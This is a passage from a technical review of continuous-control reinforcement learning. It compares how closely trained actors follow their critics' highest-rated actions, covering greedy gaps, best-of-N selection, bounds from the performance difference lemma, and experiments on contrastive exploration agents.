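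*Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* repeated the comparison in 2025 with Q3C, whose critic has a built-in maximum. The restricted tasks follow the same design, and the figures are average returns over ten seeds:

| Task | TD3, standard | TD3, restricted | Q3C, standard | Q3C, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 9,985 | 2,277 | 9,469 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 3,113 | 1,407 | 3,206 | 1,974 |

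TD3 keeps 23% of its return on Half-Cheetah and 45% on Hopper, while Q3C keeps 46% and 62%. Q3C always takes the action its critic rates highest, so its losses must have other causes, such as a harder task or a less accurate critic. The same causes probably account for part of TD3's drop. The Hopper difference is also weak evidence, because the standard deviation of returns across seeds was above 1,100 for both methods.

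NAF's score on restricted Half-Cheetah complicates the explanation. NAF averaged 4,867, more than either TD3 or Q3C, even though its critic is quadratic in the action and so has only one peak. An agent evidently didn't need to represent several peaks to do well there. Having a critic that is easy to maximise may have mattered more than having one that represents the peaks accurately.

### Small gaps on standard tasks

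Marino and colleagues measured their small amortization gaps on SAC agents in standard MuJoCo tasks, using 100 states from the agents' own runs and averaging over five seeds. In each state, they started from the mean and variance the actor chose and improved them with 100 steps of Adam, a gradient-based optimiser. They used the resulting improvement in SAC's objective as their estimate of the amortization gap.

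They searched only near the current policy because a critic tends to be more accurate there. The search therefore leaves out any part of the gap that comes from higher-rated actions farther away.

Marino and colleagues gave trained agents 50 extra gradient steps before each action and saw no noticeable change in returns, so they concluded that these gaps barely affect evaluation.

More accurate optimisation did help during training. Marino and colleagues replaced the standard actor with *iterative amortization*, in which a network takes in the current action distribution and the slope of the objective, and outputs a better distribution. It repeats this five times per action by default. Agents with this network matched or outperformed standard SAC on every task, and their estimated gaps were smaller on average. In tests with one, two and five repetitions, more repetitions generally brought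 higher returns and smaller gaps.

They attribute the difference between training and evaluation to the data the agent collects. During training, the agent takes actions the critic rates highly, and the critic can learn from the results whether those actions are as good as predicted. At evaluation the critic no longer learns, so an overestimated action stays overestimated. Five extra repetitions at evaluation reduced the estimated gap further but slightly lowered returns on Half-Cheetah and Walker.

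Besides accuracy, the two kinds of agent differ in how they explore and how pessimistic their value estimates are. Iterative amortization can reach different peaks from different random starts, which makes exploration more varied. On Walker, even a single repetition beat the standard actor, and Marino and colleagues suspect this was mainly because it had access to several peaks. Giving the standard actor a distribution with several peaks removed much of its disadvantage on Hopper and Walker, but not on Half-Cheetah. The iterative agents also trained with more pessimistic value estimates, because their stronger optimisation otherwise exploited the critic's errors.

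### Why the two studies differ

The restricted tasks create separate hills, so the distant part of the gap is likely to be large. Jain and colleagues looked for actions on other hills, while Marino and colleagues improved the actor's choice on its current hill. Their results are compatible because the local part of an actor's gap can be almost zero even when the actor misses a much better action on another hill.

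Value estimates also have several peaks in some states of standard tasks. Marino and colleagues ran their iterative optimiser ten times per state and found states in Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant (a four-legged robot) where the runs ended at clearly different actions. They measured how far apart these actions were, but not how much their values differed. If the peaks are about equally high, an actor that finds only one of them loses little value, which would explain why a single actor performs well on these tasks.

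Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained an actor to maximise a weighted sum of past advantage estimates minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed initial policy. They compared its output with the best action found by random sampling followed by gradient ascent from several starts. The test covered 256 fixed states at 200 checkpoints in each of ten runs, on the standard tasks Ant, Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker.

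The normalised gap rose early in training and then levelled off. The weakening penalty may explain the early rise. With the settings used, its weight falls from 0.5 in the first iteration to about 0.1 in the hundredth, and an objective dominated by a simple penalty is easier for an actor to maximise than one dominated by learned values. The plateau could come from lag, since the objective keeps changing, or from compromise, since the actor has only two layers of 64 units. Freezing the objective at one checkpoint and training the actor further would show which of these is the cause.

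Gao and colleagues also replaced the actor with a numerical optimiser that computed each action directly, throughout training. The returns below are averages over the four tasks on a common scale, with a margin of two standard errors:

| Method of choosing actions | Normalised return | Training time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 626 s |
| Optimiser without gradients | 1.03 ± 0.09 | 2,516 s |
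| Optimiser with gradients | 1.25 ± 0.09 | 5,004 s |

The gradient-based optimiser had the highest average, but its margin of error overlaps with the actor's, so the actor's remaining errors had little effect on performance on these tasks, even during training. Accurate optimisation helped less here than in the results of Marino and colleagues. However, neither optimiser guarantees the best action, and the penalty may smooth away some of the lower peaks a plain critic would have.

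No study here uses the same agents to measure both how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much comes from the search. Running a local climb and a wide search on the same checkpoints, in restricted and unrestricted versions of one task, would measure both.

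## Replacing the actor with the critic's best action

A greedy gap is the difference between two of the critic's estimates, so it can't show whether closing it would improve the agent's performance. To test that, one can keep the trained critic, replace the actor with a search for the action the critic rates highest, and compare the two agents' returns. The return may rise if the search finds better actions that the actor missed, or fall if it picks actions that the critic overrates.

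### Running the test

The original agent and the replacement agent use the same checkpoint, and neither learns during the test. If the actor outputs a distribution, the replacement agent can draw N actions from it in each state and take the one the critic rates highest. At N = 1 it behaves like the original agent, and a larger N shifts its choices toward actions the critic rates more highly. If the actor outputs a single action, the other candidates must come from another source, such as an imitation network or a wide search. The tester runs the comparison at N = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and records both the return and the improvement the critic predicted.

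A random choice among the N candidates serves as a control. Lin, Shan and colleagues tested this control on a simulated robot arm that rearranges two cubes. The arm succeeded in 7.2% of attempts with a single action from an imitation network, 6.7% with a random choice among 32 actions, and 77.1% when the critic chose among four. The improvement therefore came from the critic's ranking rather than the extra sampling.

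Both agents should face the same starting states and random numbers, so that luck affects them equally. Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adjoint Guidance Flow* to test a small network that nudges a robot's actions towards higher critic values. They ran 75 pairs of attempts on a real robot arm, with one attempt in each pair using the nudges and the other not. Both attempts had the same outcome in 54 pairs, only the nudged one succeeded in 17, and only the original one succeeded in 4. If the nudges made no difference, each of the 21 pairs with different outcomes would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least this lopsided would occur 0.7% of the time.

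The tester should choose N on different seeds from those used for the final result. For two of their three critics, Lin, Shan and colleagues chose N for each task from six settings, using the same seeds as their reported results. If six settings are equally good and their measured success rates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest measured rate will be about 3.8 points too high on average.

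A finer version of the test replaces one action at a time. In *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, Singh (2026) restores a simulator to a saved state, executes the action a critic rates highest, and lets a fixed policy finish the run. Repeating this from the same state with another action and the same random numbers shows how much that one choice changes the outcome. To test an actor this way, the actor itself should finish the run, because its critic estimates an action's value given that the actor chooses every later action.

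### How much a gap can cost

The link between single choices and the whole return is the *performance difference lemma*. Let π be the actor, π′ the replacement agent and V^π the actor's true state values. For any run of π′ through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the return can be written as

Σ γᵗ rₜ = V^π(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [ rₜ + γV^π(sₜ₊₁) − V^π(sₜ) ]

The equation holds because the values cancel: each γV^π(sₜ₊₁) meets the −V^π of the same state one step later, and the remaining −V^π(s₀) cancels the first term. On average, rₜ + γV^π(sₜ₊₁) equals Q^π(sₜ,aₜ), where aₜ is the action π′ takes. Averaging over runs therefore gives

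average return of π′ − average return of π = E[ Σ γᵗ ( Q^π(sₜ,π′(sₜ)) − V^π(sₜ) ) ]

If the critic is exact and π′ is greedy, each term in the round brackets is the actor's greedy gap in that state. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if no gap is larger than ε, one replacement can gain at most ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1.

A task with a single state reaches this limit. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and action A gives a reward of 0.99 at every step while action B gives 1. An actor that always takes A has a return of 99. Taking B once and then returning to A is worth 1 + 0.99 × 99 = 99.01, so the gap is only 0.01, but always taking B has a return of 100, a gain of 1. That gain is small compared with 99, but in a goal-reaching task where the return can't exceed 1, a bound of 1 doesn't limit the possible gain.

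The states in the lemma come from runs of the replacement agent. A slightly different early action can lead that agent to states the actor never visits, where the gaps may be larger, so the tester should measure gaps on both agents' runs.

The lemma also holds if π′ is the optimal policy. In any state, the optimal policy's action can't have a higher Q^π than the greedy action. So if the critic is exact and the gap is never above ε, the actor's return is within ε/(1 − γ) of the best possible return.

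### Greedy error and value error

Real critics are inexact. If each of the critic's estimates is off by at most δ, the estimate for the greedy action may be δ too high and the one for the actor's action δ too low, or the reverse, so the true advantage of switching lies between G(s) − 2δ and G(s) + 2δ. With an average gap of 0.01, δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the replacement could change the return by anything from −3 to +5. A gain is certain only if the average gap is larger than 2δ.

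Small differences in value are also the least reliable in practice. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the critic ordered 71% of candidate pairs correctly when the difference between its two values was in the top quarter, but only 53% when it was in the lower half.

The errors accumulate when training alternates between critic and actor. Suppose that in every round the critic is within δ of the current policy's true values, and the new actor's action is within ε of the critic's maximum. After many rounds, the policy's value in any state falls short of the optimal value by at most

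(ε + 2δ) / (1 − γ)²

To see why, let c = ε + 2δ. The true value of the new actor's action is within c of the best action's, so by the lemma the new policy is worse than the old one by at most c/(1 − γ). Exact policy iteration would shrink the distance to the optimum by at least a factor of γ per round. With the errors, a distance of e becomes at most γe + c/(1 − γ) after one round, and repeating this brings the distance to at most c/(1 − γ)² in the limit.

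For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 500. The actor's failure to maximise contributes 100 and the critic's error contributes 400, so a perfect maximiser would remove only a fifth of the bound. Real losses are usually far smaller than the bound, but these proportions are still informative. If the policy has stopped changing, the critic evaluates the same actor whose gap the tester measures, and the bound falls to (ε + 2δ)/(1 − γ), or 5.

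### Three policies from one critic

In most actor-critic agents the two errors are hard to separate, because the actor's actions enter the critic's training. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, avoided this by training critics on fixed datasets without any actor. They then turned each critic into a policy in three ways:

- Weighted imitation trains an actor to copy the dataset's actions, with a weight of exp(α(Q − V)) on each, so better actions count for more.
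- Gradient training moves an actor up the critic's slope and adds an imitation term, as in TD3+BC.
- Best-of-N selection lets the critic choose among N actions from an imitation network.

The study covered eight tasks, each with two kinds of critic, in 15,488 training runs. The gradient-trained actor matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of the 16 settings, counting one-point differences as ties. The exception was a robot arm controlled from images, where the gradient-trained actor scored 20 and weighted imitation scored 23. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than how the critic was trained, which contradicted the common view that poor value estimates were the main obstacle.

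One of the tasks is goal-reaching. A simulated four-legged robot must get from any place in a large maze to any other. One critic was contrastive. The other came from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates the value of the best actions in the data without evaluating actions outside it.

| Critic | Weighted imitation | Gradient-trained actor | Best of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
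| Contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |

With weighted imitation, the actor trained on the contrastive critic scores 14 points lower than the one trained on the IQL critic, but with gradient training the two score equally well. A poor return from one extraction method is therefore weak evidence against the critic. Best-of-N selection did not beat the gradient-trained actor with either critic, so this task gives no evidence that gradient training missed better actions, at least among those the imitation network would propose.

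Park and colleagues attribute the weakness of weighted imitation partly to how it uses the data. An action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so a few examples can dominate training and the actor overfits to them. Weighted imitation also keeps the actor's actions within the range of those in the dataset, whereas a gradient-trained actor can move a little beyond that range.

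### States the actor has not seen

In the same study, Park and colleagues examined where actors go wrong. They measured how far the agent's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: those in the training data, held-out states from the same dataset, and those the agent reached by acting. They then let agents trained offline continue to learn from new experience on six tasks. In many of these tasks, the error fell in the states the agent reached and stayed flat in the other two sets. The error in the states the agent reached was also the best predictor of performance.

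An actor can therefore choose well in states like those in its data and still fail because it acts poorly in other states. A greedy-gap test on the training data would miss this failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge that distance from an expert's action overstates the error where several actions are equally good.

They tested two corrections that use the critic while the agent is acting. *On-the-fly policy extraction* moves each action one step up the critic's slope:

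a ← a + β · ∂Q/∂a

With a step size of β = 0.3, the setting for the maze tasks, a component with a slope of 0.5 moves by 0.15. The best step size ranged from 0.0003 in a kitchen task to 1 in two running tasks.

*Test-time training* changes the actor's weights instead. It freezes the critic and continues to train the actor on states from both the dataset and the actor's own runs. A penalty discourages the actor from moving away from the original. The original actors had trained for 500,000 or 1 million steps, and training continued to as many as 2 million. The penalty weight ranged from 0.01 to 5.

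In many of the eight tasks, both corrections beat the unmodified actor and best-of-16 selection. However, the original actors were trained by weighted imitation, which never uses the critic's gradient. An actor trained with that gradient probably gains less from another step along it, except in states unlike those it trained on.

### Best-of-N selection in recent agents

Lin, Shan and colleagues came closest to a replacement test of a trained actor. On a button puzzle for a simulated robot arm, they drew N candidates either from an actor trained partly on the critic's value or from a pure imitation network, and let an IQL critic choose. The table gives success rates in per cent:

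| Source of candidates | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor trained partly on the critic | 32.0 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Imitation network | 0.0 | 32.0 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 |

Using the critic to pick the better of two actions sampled from the actor doubled the success rate, so the actor had not learned many of the distinctions the critic could make between actions. Beyond N = 2 samples, the actor's results show no clear trend, since the standard deviation at N = 4 is 10.6 points.

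The imitation network overtakes the actor at N = 8. Lin, Shan and colleagues argue that training on the critic's values moves the actor's samples towards overestimated actions, so the critic has worse candidates to choose from. The imitation network's 9-point lead at N = 16 supports this only weakly, because both results have standard deviations of about 8.

Over 30 goal-reaching tasks, replacing the IQL agent's actor with best-of-N selection from an imitation network raised average success from 47.9% to 68.5%, although this includes the benefit of choosing N on the reported seeds. In a large maze, however, a contrastive agent using its own actor succeeded in 88% of attempts, compared with 34% to 49% for best-of-N agents with three other critics. Lin, Shan and colleagues did not apply best-of-N selection to the contrastive critic, so the comparison can't show whether the critic or the actor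 explains the higher success rate.

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, compared best-of-16 selection with an actor trained on the critic's value and kept close to an imitation network. With their improved method of training critics, the success rates in per cent were:

| Task | Best of 16 | Trained actor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 96.2 | 65.2 |
| Robot arm with three cubes | 36.2 | 31.2 |
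| Robot arm with two cubes | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Robot arm placing a square nut on a rod | 42.5 | 61.0 |

Neither method is consistently better. The results also reflect more than how each agent chooses its final action, because each critic's training targets used its own agent's next actions and each agent collected its own new data. Replacing the actor's action with the critic's best action at a single checkpoint removes both differences.

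In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used a critic to improve a large pretrained robot policy that follows written instructions. They either trained the policy towards higher critic values or left it unchanged and chose the action the critic rated highest out of 32 samples. When they trained on several simulated pick-up tasks at once, both methods beat a policy that imitated successful attempts. The critic-trained policy did so by 43 to 50 percentage points, and choosing from 32 samples did so by 15 to 21.

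The order reversed for some objects that were absent from training. With 144 training tasks, best-of-32 selection picked up wine bottles in 44% of attempts, while the critic-trained policy did so in 12%, well below the original policy. Selection leaves the policy unchanged, so the improvement on bottles must come from the critic, whose ratings carried over to the new object better than the trained policy's actions did. This fits Park and colleagues' finding about unseen states.

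### When greedier choices lower the return

A larger N also makes it more likely that an error by the critic determines the action. Suppose 2% of candidates are useless actions with a true value of 0, but the critic rates them at 0.9. The other candidates' true values are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the critic rates them correctly. The critic will choose a useless action whenever at least one is among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ᴺ.

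| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value for the chosen action | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| True value of the chosen action | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The critic's estimate rises steadily with N, while the true value peaks at N = 4 and then falls. *GEM* (2026) describes this as a limit on how much extra computation can help an offline agent. In the two-cube task of Lin, Shan and colleagues, success likewise fell from 77% at N = 4 to 62% at N = 32.

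Kim and colleagues report a much more severe case. A large robot policy trained only by imitation succeeded in 75.4% of attempts on one group of tasks. They then let a critic choose among N of its samples:

| N | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's predicted advantage over the average sample | 0.224 | 0.344 | 0.446 |
| Success rate | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

They attribute the collapse to actions the critic overestimated, having checked that the ranking wasn't reversed and that the samples were independent. Single fatal actions can't fully explain the collapse. If each failure came from a single fatal action, even a critic that picked a fatal candidate whenever one was available would succeed at least 32% of the time with four samples (0.754⁴). The critic must also have favoured actions that cause failure only in combination.

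Small changes to the action that raised the same critic's value did no harm, with success between 76.0% and 76.4%. On a smaller robot policy with its own critics, best-of-N selection changed success by at most 1.4 points in any group of tasks. An actor that moves only slightly towards higher values can thus protect the agent from its critic's errors. Marino and colleagues saw a mild case of the same effect, with slightly lower returns on two tasks after extra optimisation at evaluation.

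Contrastive critics may be especially prone to misranking actions. They are trained to compare goals for a given action, but choosing an action requires comparing actions for a given goal. A perfect contrastive critic would get both comparisons right, but Singh found that trained ones often don't. On eight simulated tasks, they ranked a true future goal above a random one at least 96% of the time. Yet in a small problem with known values, they chose worse actions than random choice would.

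In that problem the agent moves a point on a plane, and an action's value is minus the remaining distance to the goal. The training data contained only moves up to 0.4 long, and the best move was always within that range, but 71% of the 256 candidates were longer. An ordinary critic's choice fell short of the best candidate by 0.08 on average, a random choice by 0.57 and the standard contrastive critic's choice by 0.98. As the number of candidates grew, the contrastive critic's score for its choice rose while that choice's true value fell.

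### Remedies for overestimation

When an actor shifts towards actions the critic overestimates, the inflated values enter the critic's training targets and spread the error to earlier states. A common remedy, from TD3 (2018), is to use the lower of two critics' values in those targets. Korniak and colleagues use the lowest value from a group of critics, both in the training targets and when ranking candidate actions.

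In the earlier example of 100 equally good actions, one critic's highest estimate averaged about 0.75 against a true value of 0.5. If a second critic has independent errors of the same size and the agent ranks actions by the lower of the two estimates, that average falls to about 0.64. The overestimate remains, and it shrinks less if the two critics make similar errors. In the collapse that Kim and colleagues report, the critic already combined several estimates pessimistically.

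Pessimistic value estimates improve the choice of action only if they are used to rank the actions. *CARE-VI* (2026) tests this in an artificial problem whose best action is known. Ranking actions by the critics' mean estimate minus their disagreement brought the choice closer to the best action. Re-evaluating the chosen action with another critic corrected its estimated value but did not change the choice.

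Too much pessimism can reduce success. Lin, Shan and colleagues varied the weight of a penalty that lowers the critic's values for actions outside the data. The actor took the fewest unusual actions at a weight of 2, but success peaked at 10 and fell at higher weights, perhaps because a strong penalty also shrinks the differences in value between good and bad actions in the data.

Limiting the choice to actions like those in the data guards against errors on unfamiliar actions, but an imitation network will almost never propose a good action that is missing from the data. The restriction also can't correct a critic that misranks familiar actions. In a simple maze task, Singh drew 64 candidate actions from a model of the dataset's behaviour and used a separate group of critics to judge the choices. The contrastive critic with embeddings of length 1 chose actions that the separate group rated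 worse than the average candidate.

Abraham and colleagues use recorded runs to correct the critic. If the rewards along a run plus the estimated value at its end exceed the estimate at its start, training raises the starting estimate. If a later estimate implies that the run did better than the best action at an earlier state could, training lowers the later estimate. They tested this in a giant maze where every reward is −1 or 0, so no true value can be above zero. With ordinary training, the average estimate rose above zero in 14 of 15 training runs, in some cases beyond 900, and the agents solved none of the five tasks. With the correction, the estimates stayed in the possible range and average success was 75.7%.

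One of this method's penalties lowers the critic's value for a recorded action whenever that value exceeds the value of the agent's own choice in the same state. This shrinks the greedy gap by changing the critic, so a small gap is weaker evidence that the actor has learned to choose the actions the critic rates highest.

### Reading the gap and the return together

| Greedy gap | Return when the critic chooses | Likely meaning | Example |
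|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About the same | The actor already takes nearly the best action the search can find | SAC agents of Marino and colleagues on standard tasks |
| Large | Rises | The critic ranks actions usefully and the actor doesn't follow the ranking | Button puzzle: from 32% to 64% with two candidates |
| Large | Falls | The critic overestimates its favourite actions, and the actor mostly avoids them | Large robot policy: from 75% to 10% with four candidates |

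A small gap can noticeably affect the return if it recurs at every step, because, by the lemma, the losses add up over the whole run. A large gap can leave the return unchanged. In Singh's maze task, an ordinary critic ranked the candidates much better than the standard contrastive one, but replacing a single action with each critic's choice produced returns that differed by only 0.005, too little to distinguish from zero. Later actions may make up for one poor one, so showing that a gap is harmless also requires replacing the actor for whole runs.

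The same agent can belong in different rows in different situations. The critic-trained policy of Korniak and colleagues did well on forks, which resemble the spatulas it had trained on, and badly on wine bottles. Averaging over both objects would hide the states where the critic's choice is the better one, so the tester should compare returns separately for familiar and unfamiliar situations.

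## Checking an explanation that assumes greedy choice

Researchers often explain an agent's behaviour by describing which actions its critic rates highly. Bastankhah and colleagues do this for an agent that explores well without any reward. They support the explanation with theorems and experiments, but they don't measure how closely the actor follows the critic.

### An agent with one distant goal

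The contrastive agent pursues the same goal in every training run, such as a block lying in the correct bin. It gets no rewards, no demonstrations and no easier practice goals. Liu and colleagues, who introduced this agent, tried random actions on three robot-arm tasks and saw no success in 600,000 attempts at each. Their agent first put the block in the bin after about 9,300 attempts on average, and first put a lid on a box after about 3,200. Well before those successes, it had learned to move the arm and push objects around.

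Until the agent first reaches a goal, the critic has no successful run to learn from, so its scores for that goal are little more than guesses. Bastankhah and colleagues explain how such scores can still guide exploration. They measure a state's *goal similarity* by the inner product ψ(s)·ψ(g), which lies between −1 and 1 because both embeddings have length 1. In their account, the actor heads for states with high goal similarity. If the goal isn't there, training the critic lowers the goal similarity of the visited states, and the agent moves on to others.

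### The two theorems

Theorem 1 covers the actor's half of this explanation. It assumes that, after training, the embedding of a state and action equals the average embedding of the future states s_f, with earlier states weighted more heavily (the *alignment assumption*).

φ(s,a) = E[ψ(s_f)]

Taking the inner product of both sides with ψ(g) gives

φ(s,a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ)·ψ(g) ]

The left side is the critic's score. The right side is proportional to the return of an agent whose reward in each state is that state's similarity to the goal. Suppose that after one action the agent spends 60% of its future in a room with similarity 0.8 and 40% in a corridor with similarity 0.1, while after another action it stays in the corridor. The first action scores 0.52 and the second scores 0.1, so the greedy action leads to the room, whether or not the goal is there.

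The assumption can't hold exactly in most cases, because averaging different vectors of length 1 gives a shorter vector. The appendix supports it in two special cases. If the stored runs have no states in common, training gives all the states in a run the same embedding. The critic can then distinguish one run from another but not progress within a run. If the embeddings spread evenly over all directions, the average future embedding points the same way as φ(s,a) but is only about 0.016 times as long for the 64-number embeddings of the continuous agent. A constant factor doesn't change which action has the highest score, so the argument still holds.

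The equation holds for any action the actor takes. It identifies what the actor's training pushes towards, but it doesn't show that the actor reaches the maximum.

Theorem 2, which concerns the critic, assumes that the agent explores a region without the goal, that ψ(g) stays fixed, and that all other embeddings start as the same multiple of ψ(g) plus independent random noise. With large batches and small training steps, those embeddings very probably end up at right angles to ψ(g), so their goal similarity is zero.

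This happens because the contrastive loss depends only on differences between embeddings, so a component they all share doesn't help reduce the loss. Training lengthens the part of each embedding that distinguishes it from the others, and rescaling to length 1 then shrinks the shared part. For example, if an embedding has a shared component of length 0.8 and a distinctive part of length 0.6, lengthening the distinctive part to 0.66 leaves a shared component of about 0.77 after rescaling.

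No theorem covers what happens after the first success. Bastankhah and colleagues observe that similarity then rises along the successful path, which leads the agent back to the goal.

### Where greedy choice enters

Theorem 2 takes the stored experience as given. For the agent to keep reaching new places, the actor must head for the states with high similarity. Bastankhah and colleagues test this account in the original agent, which uses neural networks, and in a simplified *tabular* model, which stores a separate embedding for each state in a table. The two choose actions differently.

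| | Tabular model | Continuous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 16 numbers per state, in a table | 64 numbers, from neural networks |
| Score of an action | Goal similarity of the next state, which the model knows in advance | φ(s,a)·ψ(g), which reflects the whole future |
| Choice of action | Sampled from the soft-greedy formula | Output of a trained actor with two layers of 256 units |
| When a change in the critic affects actions | At the next step | After the actor has trained on it |

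The tabular model chooses actions soft-greedily by construction. It solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The states it visited most often had lower goal similarity before the first success and higher goal similarity afterwards. A version that stored one similarity number for each pair of states, instead of embeddings, needed about 100 times as much experience. These results show that soft-greedy choice and low-dimensional embeddings are enough to produce this kind of exploration, but they don't show that the continuous agent explores for the same reason.

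The published settings don't include the tabular model's temperature, so it isn't clear how close its choices were to strictly greedy ones.

The continuous agent pursues one goal, but Liu and colleagues train its actor on many goals, and they found that training it on the single goal alone lowered performance. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026), a later study of contrastive agents, draws the actor's training goals from states that the agent has already reached. If the single-goal agent does the same, its actor never trains on the commanded goal before the first success. Until then, its actions for that goal would depend entirely on generalisation from other goals, and this is when the explanation relies most on the actor.

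### Experiments that alter the embeddings

Bastankhah and colleagues tested the link between goal similarity and behaviour with three experiments on the continuous agent, using a maze of four connected rooms.

One experiment used checkpoints from different stages of training and started the agent closer to the goal than usual. The agent went to the nearest region of high goal similarity, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal, as the explanation predicts. But the actor may have had little training on states near the goal, so it could also have been repeating movements it had learned elsewhere. Comparing its actions at those starting points with the actions the critic rates highest would help distinguish these possibilities.

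Another experiment fixed the embeddings of a patch of states in the top-right room to equal the goal's embedding. The agent visited that room much more often than a control agent did, and it often detoured through the patch on successful runs to the real goal.

They also gave every state in one room the opposite of the goal's embedding, ψ(s) = −ψ(g). The agent avoided the room during both training and testing, and found other routes to the goal. The appendix reports the same effect for two different rooms.

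Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies when the edits began or whether the actor kept training afterwards, but the agent's structure suggests that the actor did train on the altered critic. The score of an action is φ(s,a)·ψ(g), which doesn't include a patch state's ψ(s), so setting ψ(s) to ψ(g) changes no action's score at first. As the critic trains, it moves the φ of actions that lead into the patch towards ψ(s), which now equals ψ(g), and their scores rise. The actor's inputs are the state and the goal, not the embeddings, so its behaviour would change only if it trained on the new scores.

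The patch and room experiments are good causal evidence that the agent's behaviour comes to follow the critic's scores during training. The effect includes both attraction and avoidance, and Bastankhah and colleagues predicted it from their theory.

They don't show that each action is the one the critic rates highest. Suppose an actor always moves 45° away from the best direction, alternating between left and right. It still reaches the patch, in about 1.4 times as many steps as a greedy actor, and a map of the rooms it visits would look much the same. If an action's value is the cosine of its angle from the best direction, this actor has a greedy gap of 0.29 in every state, compared with an average of 1 for a random direction.

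### Editing the critic with the actor frozen

A sharper test is to edit the critic after training and leave the actor frozen. The edit will change the agent's behaviour at once if the agent searches for the critic's highest-rated action, but not if a separate actor chooses the action, because the actor doesn't use the critic when it acts.

The edit must change action scores. To make the agent avoid a room, the tester can fix that room's state embeddings at −ψ(g) and keep training only the critic's other embeddings on the stored experience. If a route spends 30% of its discounted future in the room and the room's similarity falls from 0.5 to −1, the alignment assumption implies that the score of the route's first action falls by 0.45. Subtracting a penalty only from moves that enter the room would be simpler, but a searching agent could still follow the other scores to the doorway and get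 stuck there.

In the original experiments, an agent that avoided the room collected less experience in it, which changed the critic further. With a fixed store of experience, only the edit and the extra training can change the critic. Training another copy for the same time without the edit shows how much the extra training contributes.

The tester then compares four agents from the same starting positions:

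| Agent | Expected behaviour if the explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Search over the edited critic | Avoids the room from the first run |
| Frozen actor | Takes the same routes as before |
| Actor trained further on the edited critic, now frozen | Comes to avoid the room |
| Actor trained further on the unedited critic, also frozen | Continues to enter the room |

The frozen actor is a check on the set-up. If its routes change, the edit has affected more than the critic, perhaps because the two networks share layers. For the actor that trains on the edited critic, the number of updates it needs before it avoids the room measures how far its behavior lags behind the critic, and its remaining greedy gap shows how well it follows the critic once it has had time to adjust. If the searching agent avoids the room but this actor never does, the critic's scores are a poor guide to what the actor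 learns.

The tabular model would respond like the searching agent because it computes its action probabilities from the current embeddings at every step. A tester who tried the edit only in that model would wrongly conclude that changing a trained agent's critic redirects the agent immediately.

### The nearest existing measurement

In the master's thesis *Analyzing and Simplifying Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Morisse (2024) compared the actions a contrastive agent's actor chose with the ones its critic rated highest. The agent was Eysenbach and colleagues' original version, which pursues many goals, and the task was a spiral-shaped maze. Each action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. In each state the actor reached, Morisse used the critic to score a grid of 81 actions and took the one with the highest value.

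The actor's action was 0.84 away from the critic's choice on average, compared with 1.25 for a random action. The cosine of the angle between the actor's action and the critic's choice averaged 0.38, where 1 means the same direction and random directions average 0. In a separate set of 55 states with the centre of the spiral as the goal, the two choices were almost identical near the entrance and nearly opposite in some places further in.

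The coarse grid explains little of this difference if the critic has one clear peak, because every possible action lies within 0.18 of a grid point. But Morisse measured distances and directions, not the greedy gap. Actions chosen either way often pushed the agent into walls, where the simulator cuts the movement short. Two very different actions may therefore have had almost the same effect and perhaps almost the same value.

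Morisse also replaced the actor with the critic's choice. The success rates are averages over five trained agents, each tested on 500 pairs of start and goal:

| Choice of action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained actor | 80% |
| Critic's best of 81 actions | 69% |
| Critic's best of 81 actions, with 10% random actions | 80% |
| Random | 44% |

The actor did better than an agent that always took the action the critic rated highest, so its departures from greedy choice may have helped it. Adding a few random actions to the greedy agent closed the gap, which suggests that the strictly greedy agent sometimes got stuck. Success is a crude measure here, because a run counts as successful if the agent comes within a distance of 2 of the goal, even if a wall separates them. In 8.8% of randomly drawn tasks, the agent meets this criterion before it moves.

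When Morisse trained new agents without an actor, those choosing from 25 actions reached 84% success, compared with 66% for those choosing from 81. The finer search did not improve success, which is consistent with earlier evidence that better maximisation can exploit a critic's errors.

These results show that a contrastive agent can reach its goals even though its actor often chooses actions other than the one its critic rates highest. They may not apply to the single-goal agent, which trains with a different contrastive loss and always pursues the same goal.

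### Measuring the gap for the single-goal agent

The code needed for a direct measurement is available. The explanation appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, and the project page links to code and an interactive notebook for the four-room maze. Liu and colleagues have released the code for the continuous agent. The maze is also small enough to test almost exhaustively:

| Choice | Proposal |
|---|---|
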